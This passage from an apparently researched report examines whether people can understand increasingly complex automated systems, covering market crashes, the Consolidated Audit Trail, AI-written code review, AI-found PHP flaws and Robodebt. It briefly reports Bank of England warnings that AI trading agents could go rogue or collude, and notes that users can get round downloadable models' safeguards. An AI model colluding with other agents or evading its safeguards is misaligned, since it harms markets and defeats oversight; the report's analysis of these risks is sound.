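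Five public bodies investigated, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Their *Joint Staff Report*, published in July 2015, nine months after the event, named no single cause. Trading had been exceptionally heavy, while fewer orders were waiting to absorb it. Banks had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrawn, and automated firms' share of the trading had grown.

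This is better evidence than the Flash Crash that comprehension can fall behind complexity. The investigators had detailed records from the futures exchange and the main electronic bond platforms, but still couldn't say why prices turned when they did. They had much less information about trades between banks and their customers, which may have included the decisive orders. Since 2017 brokers have had to report Treasury trades to a central system. The event may also have had no single cause, in which case the report explained as much as anyone could.

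### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the Flash Crash, investigators had to collect order records from many exchanges and brokers and match them. The SEC describes such work as "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming" in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order for American shares and listed options. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and brokers started reporting in stages in 2020. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the order and fourteen years after the crash.

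Each exchange or broker that handles an order reports what it did, along with the order's identifier. The system joins these reports into a chain, from the first instruction through every change and transfer to a trade or a cancellation. An investigator can also follow one customer across several brokers, using a code that doesn't reveal the customer's name.

The audit trail can show orders that a spoofer cancelled, which the older system for requesting brokers' records can't do because it covers only completed trades. Firms must report by 8 a.m. the day after a trade, regulators can see the raw data a day later, and the corrected and linked version is due six days after the trade. Assembling the same material used to take weeks or months.

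The audit trail wouldn't have settled the arguments about 2010 or 2014, because it doesn't include futures or Treasury bonds. Waddell & Reed's sale and Sarao's orders were in futures. Investigators would still have to combine the audit trail with records from another regulator's market, which has different rules and identifiers.

### More events for the same money

The SEC planned for about 58 billion records a day. The system recorded 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total averages about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the planned volume.

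The system's yearly operating cost has also far exceeded the SEC's 2016 estimate of $55.8 million. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was about $248 million. After several rounds of savings, they approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026.

However, the SEC (2026) reports in a March 2026 order that the system's cloud computing cost $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, although the number of events rose 41%. The cost per trillion events therefore fell by about 30%, from $1.25 million to $0.88 million. In the coverage model, this fall almost exactly offset the growth in operations, so a constant budget was enough to keep recording everything.

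Some later savings came from requiring less of the system. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) allows $18.7 million a quarter for cloud computing from the spring of 2026, a little over half the 2024 rate. To reduce costs, the SEC has relaxed the deadline for a first linked version of the data, let the system store less and stopped requiring it to reprocess all late records in the same way. The system also doesn't have to link the quotes of options market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Options quotes rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025. The audit trail therefore stays affordable partly because its order histories leave out the fastest-growing kind of activity.

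It is harder to tell whether people now explain events faster. The time from a disturbance to the official account gives a rough idea.

| Event | How long it lasted | Time to an official account |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | About half an hour | 147 days |
| Treasury market, October 2014 | 12 minutes | 271 days |
| Opening falls in shares and funds, August 2015 | Mostly the first hour of trading | About four months |
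| GameStop, January 2021 | Several days | About eight and a half months |

Brokers were already reporting share orders to the audit trail when small investors drove up the share price of GameStop, a chain of video game shops. The SEC's report on GameStop still took longer than the one on the Flash Crash. But it also covered brokers' finances and investors' motives, and officials have to agree on the wording of any such report, which faster data doesn't speed up. The timing suggests that much better records haven't yet led to much quicker public explanations, though it doesn't prove that reconstruction has become slower.

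The audit trail's future is now uncertain because of disputes over funding, governance and civil liberties that have little to do with whether it can keep up. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's division of the costs, partly because the SEC had relied on its 2016 estimates. FINRA complains that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes on the body that runs the system, which lets them impose costs on others. Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objects on civil liberties grounds. She wants people to be able to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*.

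The SEC has stopped the collection of customers' names, addresses and birth dates. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to ask the broker who was behind it. Supervisors can see less of the market as a result, but the change protects millions of investors who have done nothing wrong.

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should replace the audit trail altogether. Four months later its chairman, Paul Atkins, chose a less drastic course. In a letter published as *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026), he told his staff to draft a repeal of the 2012 rule and a new rule under which firms would report to the SEC or a body it chooses, still using the existing infrastructure and reporting formats. He expected the transition to last until late 2027.

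### Stopping a market without understanding it

Exchanges began trying to prevent another Flash Crash before investigators had explained the first. In May 2010, while SEC staff were still investigating, the agency's chairman, Mary Schapiro, described plans to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. The first pauses began in June, more than three months before the final report.

These pauses are called circuit breakers. Under current American rules, a large company's shares generally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If trading stays at that limit for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it closes until the next day. Futures exchanges have their own versions, such as CME's Velocity Logic, which Databento's *Market Halts,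 Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes as a guard against prices moving too far, too fast.

A pause in trading can halt a fall in prices even if nobody knows the cause. It gives buyers time to notice bargains and firms time to check their data for errors. The five-second pause in E-mini trading on 6 May seems to have worked this way, although the fall might have ended anyway.

The pauses for individual shares worked much less well on 24 August 2015. After heavy falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, which traders price by adding up what the shares are worth. They couldn't do that while some of the shares weren't trading. About a fifth of exchange-traded funds and similar products fell 20% or more, compared with fewer than one in twenty company shares.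 Pauses meant to calm trading in each share had made it harder to value anything that depended on several of them. The exchanges later changed how they reopen shares after a pause.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the pauses had calmed trading and done no harm, but the group had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can observe the same days without the pauses. The S&P 500 still closed 12% down on one of those days. However, a circuit breaker is meant to keep trading orderly rather than to keep prices up, and everyone understood the cause of the fall.

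A badly designed circuit breaker can encourage a crash. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading when an index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the breaker's first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended the rule. The thresholds were probably too close together, since a little more selling was enough to turn a pause into a closure.

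Limits can also stop a bad order before it reaches the market. Since 2011 American brokers have had to check orders automatically against limits on size, price and credit. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because it had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers. The old code on that server sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. The cause was simple, and a working limit on the firm's total exposure would have contained the loss.

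Such limits worked only partly at Citigroup ten years later. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which he could see only the first 18 without scrolling, and the rest of the order went to a selling program. He cancelled it after $1.4 billion of sales, which briefly pushed down several European markets. The hard limit was more useful than the warnings because it didn't depend on a person reading them.

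*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Budish, Cramton and Shim, proposed a more fundamental change. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When futures prices rise in Chicago, a firm offering the matching fund in New York wants to withdraw its old, cheap offer, and other firms race to buy at that price first. If nine equally fast firms are trying to buy, the firm trying to cancel loses nine times out of ten. It protects itself by charging every customer a little more. As machines got faster, the chances for such trades between the E-mini and the matching fund shrank from typically 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. Firms needed more speed to win, but each chance remained about as profitable.

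Their remedy is batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them all at one price. Arriving a microsecond earlier then gains a firm almost nothing, so firms have to compete on price. The auctions would also make the record easier to analyse, since investigators wouldn't have to establish the exact sequence of orders within each interval. But they wouldn't stop a crash caused by a huge sale, because a program that ignores the price can sell in every auction just as it can in a continuous market.

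Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They found about one a minute for each large company's shares, typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together the races accounted for about a fifth of trading. Earlier researchers had missed many of them because ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel. Even a complete record of trades would have left out most of these attempts. The exchange supplied records of them for this study.

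The American stock market opened as usual the morning after each disturbance, long before anyone had explained what happened. This is considerable evidence that people can live with operations they don't fully understand, provided they can contain the damage. But markets have unusual advantages. Prices show within seconds that something is wrong, and an exchange can stop everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards. The retailer's purchasing agents have no common exchange that could pause them, and nobody can reverse a delivery once customers have eaten the food. Even in the markets, exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades in 2010, so a small investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

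### AI agents and the next crash

Lynn Martin, who runs the New York Stock Exchange, said in 2025 that when she took the job, a volatile day brought roughly 350 billion order messages, and that the peak in April had reached 1.2 trillion. She attributed the increase to AI, algorithms and very fast traders, according to PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading*. Her figures don't separate AI agents from older trading programs, and April 2025 was an exceptionally turbulent month.

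Agents that choose and carry out their own trading strategies still seem rare. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52% of financial firms used AI agents, but many of those uses were in lower-risk work, so the figure doesn't show how common agents are in trading. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (20 November 2026), Ben St. Clair reports that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and personal relationships matter in the business. Traders have an interest in believing this, but they also know what their firms currently allow.

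Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined "deep trading agents" built on neural networks in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In his scenario, the agents outperform human traders for years, so investors move their money to them and the humans leave. The agents then resemble one another because nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different design. A small change in prices could switch an agent from buying to selling heavily, and an observer couldn't easily tell whether it had made a mistake or detected something important.

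Simplified explanations of an agent may not help much. Hall pointed out that one explanation can fit several networks that differ in subtle ways, and those differences may matter most under stress. He argued that a manager who chooses a complicated system over a simple one is responsible for whatever a simplified explanation leaves out. He also described a safer practice that firms already used, in which neural networks search for trading ideas and more traditional, predictable programs carry them out. This keeps the complexity in research, where people have time to study it.

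Hall stressed in 2024 that he didn't yet see these risks in the market, and in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that AI currently posed no systemic risk there, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His tone was more urgent by 12 November 2026, when Jakubowski (2026) reported his warning that agents could collude, make prices swing more and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Later that month the committee itself examined what might happen if many agents reacted alike to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

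Hall's 2024 safeguards included automatic loss limits and a kill switch for each agent. These would help a firm whose own agent had gone wrong, as Knight's program did, but they could make trouble across the whole market worse, because each firm that switches off its agent removes a possible buyer. Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, when sensible pauses in firms' systems left some shares with no bid above a penny.

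## Software: AI-written code, AI review and AI-found flaws

AI agents are still rare in trading, but they already do much of the work in software, where they write programs, review them and search them for flaws. This work leaves detailed records, so software is currently the best test of whether analysis keeps up with complexity.

Programmers usually propose changes in a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is added to the shared program. The system that stores the program keeps every earlier version and records who changed what, so an investigator can recover the program as it stood on any past day without first building anything like the Consolidated Audit Trail.

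AI's work is easier to check and undo in software than in most fields. A team can run thousands of automated tests on a change before customers use it, and go back to the previous version if something breaks. A retailer can't do either with a freight contract. So even if people keep up with AI-written code, they may still fall behind in purchasing or public administration. Falling behind in software would suggest that people will struggle in other industries too, although they may have more time to adjust there because AI use has grown unusually fast in software.

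### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic told American regulators, in a filing for its stock market listing, that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Some of that code may be wordy or disposable, so the programs haven't necessarily become 45 times as complex. But an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

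EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. In October, Google DeepMind said about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But steering a change requires much less than understanding it. An engineer who asks for a login page and accepts the result has steered the work, but may not know how the page stores passwords.

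AI's share is probably lower in most other companies. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers and managers of developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

### Three times the changes, half as many reviewers again

The most detailed evidence on review comes from one company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit their use of AI tools.

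By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many of them as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the company had 1,000 pull requests in a month of early 2025, the percentages that He and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
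|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A colleague reviewed it and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A colleague approved it without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No colleague reviewed it | 110 | 990 |
| AI reviewed it (alone or as well as a colleague) | 190 | 2,600 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. The share reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review.

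The amount of code that no person reads is harder to estimate. The person who submits an AI-written change may have studied it closely or not looked at it at all, and the same is true of a reviewer who approves it without comment. About a third of pull requests at this company had no human reviewer, but the share that nobody read could be lower or much higher.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They attracted more comments but no more rounds of revision, so extra repairs probably didn't cause the delay. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers, who didn't get faster.

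Software quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to add a feature to the same program as to fix a bug in it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Their measures also leave out system failures and defects that take longer to appear.

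These results support the view that companies can often replace comprehension with checks, at least for a while. But code review is also meant to spread knowledge. A colleague who has read a change can explain it when its author is on holiday or has left. An AI reviewer may catch the same bugs without leaving anyone else at the company who understands the code. The rate of reversals could stay stable while this knowledge was lost, and the company might notice only when someone needed an explanation quickly.

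Other data from 2025 suggest that software quality did fall at some companies that used AI heavily. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites records that Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. In those records, teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer, the average pull request was 154% larger and bug counts rose by 9%. Faros sells software for measuring developers' work, so it benefits when managers worry about bottlenecks. Google's DORA research programme, which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report, also found that heavier AI use went with faster software delivery but more releases that failed or needed urgent repair. Neither source shows that AI caused these differences, since teams that adopt AI early may also take more risks in other ways.

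Researchers who study individual code changes disagree about the direction of some effects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some find AI-written pull requests larger than human ones, while others find them smaller. Results on how often developers accept them also conflict. Many of these researchers used the same public dataset but chose different AI tools, projects and cut-off points.

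### What AI reviewers add

AI review is already normal. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on a pull request and 82% had used AI in their own reviewing. One developer said that reviews could fill eight hours a day because the changes were so large and came so fast.

People who used AI to review code found the work slightly harder than those who didn't. This may be because people with the hardest reviews are the most likely to look for help, but AI comments also take time to check. One developer checked them by opening the lines each comment referred to and judging the problem there. This is a good example of AI-assisted comprehension, because the AI narrows the search and the person still works out what is wrong.

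Other developers are less involved in review. Depending on the task, between 13% and 23% used AI to produce review comments that no person checked, and 14% had an AI agent that directed other review agents. A developer with such an agent has to understand the code, the comments and why the agent sent some changes for closer review than others. If the agent sends a dangerous change to the weakest reviewer, the developer may never find out.

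AI reviewers don't yet match people in some respects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares their comments with those of human reviewers. Developers changed the code more often after one person reviewed another's work than after a discussion involving AI. When developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers, the code's length and complexity grew more than when they adopted suggestions from people. For example, an AI reviewer might recommend an extra check for a rare error, which could make the program safer but would also give the next reader more to follow.

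*3100 Opinions* also cites a finding that when AI reviews AI-written changes, its comments focus more on style than on deeper problems. A company could therefore have an AI comment on nearly every change and still miss a bad design.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

AI has had more striking success finding security flaws, including some that people had missed or misunderstood for years. One case, from October 2026, involved PHP, a programming language used by about 69% of websites whose language the survey firm W3Techs could identify.

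Outside auditors found one of two serious flaws in PHP in 2024, but nobody then knew how an attacker could use it to take over a server. Engineers disagreed about how to fix it. Depending on the option, a fix could break existing websites, give attackers a new way to overload servers or require changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well also had other duties, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

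On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a way for an outsider to run code on a server, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). Google's security company Wiz independently found the flaws some weeks afterwards, also with AI. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Calif used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. AI helped the researchers establish in less than two weeks that the flaw was an emergency, which the 2024 auditors had not established.

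The PHP developers then needed 71 days to release the repair. They had to settle the old disagreement, write fixes for four versions of the language and keep the flaw secret until users could protect themselves. On 17 October, four days before the release, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on a decoy server. It couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. The EU and British cyber security agencies advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline, and hundreds of websites went offline.

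When the PHP fixes came out on 21 October, many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm that they had installed it (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Keeping an up-to-date list of software is a basic precaution, and it would have shown them whether they ran PHP. But suppliers also build PHP into other products, such as firewalls, and the buyer may have no way of knowing it is there.

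Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the operators acted fast enough to avert most of the expected attacks. Attackers still took control of some machines. By the end of October, the security firm Dream Research had reported a campaign that compromised 25 firewall and management servers.

Complexity and a shortage of people both contributed to the delay. A repair to one part of PHP could break programs that depended on it, and a larger team might have fixed the flaw in 2024 without understanding how dangerous it was. AI-assisted analysis made discovery much faster, and most of the remaining time went on decisions, repairs and installation.

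### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Better searching for flaws can make software safer even while AI multiplies the amount of code. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month, researchers using AI find a fifth of the remaining flaws, and programmers add 20 new ones. The number of hidden flaws then falls towards 100. If the programmers instead write three times as much code and make mistakes at the same rate, the number still falls, but only towards 300.

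But the repair work comes much sooner than the benefit. In the first month, the researchers report 200 flaws. If the maintainers can fix 50 a month, most of the flaws remain, and anyone who learns of them can exploit them. Although the program is better understood, its users may be in more danger for a time.

Maintainers also have to separate real flaws from imaginary ones. In early 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a program that much of the internet uses to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. People had been sending them large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, and fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that by the spring good reports had mostly replaced the bad ones, but there were so many that he spent hours a day on them. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people who only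 wanted money, while better AI models improved the reports of those who remained.

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had a similar experience. Between July and October 2026 it published 15 vulnerabilities and reviewed more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. People made the decisions and worked on every fix. The Foundation had 11 contracted developers at the end of 2025, and it spent about $139,000 more that year than it received in donations.

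Larger organisations have repaired flaws much faster. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, including 271 it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. This is some of the best evidence that comprehension can catch up, because engineers found and removed problems that earlier methods had missed. But both organisations employ many engineers and can send updates directly to users' browsers. PHP updates take longer to reach servers, as Barnes (2026) and an engineer who worked on the fixes discuss in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

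When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Most had been found very recently, so the figure doesn't prove that the backlog would last. It does show why Anthropic kept the details secret. A description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers as much as it helps the software's maintainers, and attackers can use it without first checking that they won't break anyone's website.

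Software remains at risk after a patch is published, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find out what changed, then attack machines that still run the old one. Mozilla calls the time between adding a fix to its code and delivering it to most users the "patch gap", and warns that AI can help attackers to exploit it. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned banks of the same danger. She noted that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced ones, and that users can get around the downloadable models' safeguards. Banks therefore can't assume that only careful companies will have these abilities.

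### Hurried patches and the November outages

A software patch can do damage that restoring the previous version doesn't undo. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start, so staff had to repair them by hand.

A series of failures in November 2026 led many people to wonder whether AI was to blame. On 11 November, a fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other services around the world. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on 17 November.

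*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that officials and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI agents hadn't caused its failure, which it traced in part to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Large organisations have failures like these every year, and several can fall in one week by chance.

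The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to AI-found flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after the PHP repairs some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. If Clayton was right, AI-assisted analysis contributed indirectly, by leading technicians to install an urgent repair on systems whose response they couldn't fully predict.

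More repairs of this kind are likely. On the day of the NSA's outage, American cyber authorities urged organisations to install an update for Java, another widely used language, in which Calif had used AI to find a flaw. Installing such an update at once may break something, but testing it for two weeks gives attackers that long to work out what it repairs. AI could run many of those tests in an afternoon. It would need a realistic copy of the operator's systems, though, and in October many operators were still trying to find out whether they had PHP.

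## Public administration: automated decisions and AI-written submissions

In public administration, an automated mistake can continue for years because the people it harms often can't prove it and the officials who could stop it have little reason to look. Two such mistakes, in Australia and Michigan, came from programs far simpler than today's AI, so they help to test whether complexity is what prevents people from discovering errors.

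### Robodebt and MiDAS

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". These benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. If people didn't supply payslips, the department spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

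Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits, and she gets a bill.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In early 2017 officials acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. The legal error rate was much higher, because debts based only on income averaging had no lawful basis.

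The people who received the letters did much to expose the scheme. They compared their cases online, and community lawyers took on some of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued even though members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging and several watchdogs held inquiries. The government conceded only in November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid took a test case to the Federal Court.

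Michigan's unemployment agency had already made almost the same mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used a program called MiDAS to look for people who had worked while claiming benefits. Employers reported quarterly wages, and the agency often averaged them over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 each week, including the eight weeks without work. MiDAS sent such people a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they didn't answer in time. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum.

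The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) puts the total at roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. Reviewers re-examined 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found 93% of them wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). The share of false flags was higher than in the earlier example, where fewer than one flag in eleven was real, and nobody checked these flags before the penalties went out. A wider review later that year reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 fraud findings, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

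Lawyers for the unemployed noticed a surge in appeals and traced it to its cause. One of them, Steve Gray, later ran the agency, according to BridgeDetroit. Congressman Sander Levin pressed for the review. The victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the Ford School (2024).

### Why two simple rules lasted for years

Anyone who has done seasonal work could see the flaw in income averaging, so complexity can't explain why the practice lasted. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging didn't comply with benefits law. The Royal Commission gathered over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked on how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal. The Commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information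 Commissioner, two of the bodies meant to protect the public, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

Secrecy did more damage than complexity. The tribunal's early rulings were private and the department didn't appeal against them, so other recipients couldn't learn from those cases. Ordinary care and candour would have stopped both schemes, so they are weak evidence that complexity outgrows comprehension.

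Automation still made the harm much larger. Australian officials had previously pursued about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and under Robodebt they sent about that many letters a week. Staff who have to phone an employer about each case will eventually learn that the student left the job in December. The department passed this checking to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from five years earlier.

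Involving staff did not reliably prevent errors. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 47.5% of the findings they had examined in Michigan cases where staff had played some part. Nearly three-quarters of those reversals involved averaged wages. These cases may have differed from the ones the computer decided alone, but officials who used the same faulty figure as the computer often reached the same wrong conclusion.

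Complexity did matter in a different way, because the program was too simple for the law it was supposed to apply. Australian governments had amended benefits law more than 20 times since 1980, largely to encourage part-time and casual work, and averaging did not account for these changes. An expert who examined averaging for the Commission explains on Austaxpolicy that it assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people with irregular hours.

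People now have AI advisers that could probably explain what was wrong with such a bill and draft the appeal, and public bodies are receiving submissions written with AI.

### More submissions for the same officials

American federal courts have some of the best records. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% involved people representing themselves. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports the paper's finding that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year, when self-represented people filed 41,490 cases. The growth was in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where a clear account of the facts helps a lot, and there was almost none in patent cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds a similar rise among plaintiffs.

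Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before AI writing tools spread. By mid-2025, filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of self-represented cases had risen to more than two and a half times their earlier level. Judges weren't finishing the cases any faster, and only Congress can create more judgeships. Since everyone gained access to AI at about the same time, Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that it caused the rise. They see little change in the quality of the cases, so many of the new litigants may have claims as good as earlier ones.

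British figures are less clear. Information requests to government departments rose 21% in 2025, to 46,545. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI is probably one cause. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the country's information regulator (ICO), says only that AI "may explain" the increase. *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) shows that requests to departments were only about 2% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, while the share answered on time fell from 91% to 88%. Across all the central bodies it covers, requests fell by 10% and a larger share were answered on time, but this was mostly because the National Archives had dealt with a large number of requests for old military records.

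Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which covers English councils, rose 33% in a year, to 27,625. In *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, the ombudsman reports this rise, blames failing services and doesn't mention AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have analysed AI's role.

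An AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester, according to Peters's *Drowning in AI tide*. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, by longwall, describes a resident who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about one housing scheme, including an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. Planners can't discard such material, because the law requires them to consider every representation, as RTPI's *Are we consulting with people* explains.

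Letters written with AI can reflect better public understanding of decisions while leaving officials with a poorer grasp of the cases before them. A tenant may learn from a chatbot that she can challenge a decision, but the official who receives her letter among 1,600 others has less time to understand each one. So far the problem is mainly volume. More staff would help, but councils told Peters that they couldn't afford to hire them.

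### How Consult sorts responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, then read everything and record which themes each response contains. A government AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to do most of this work.

Consult groups all the answers to a question by topic and condenses the groups into a list of themes. Policy officials can merge, split, add or rename themes. A language model then assigns one or more themes to each answer. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials open the original answers.

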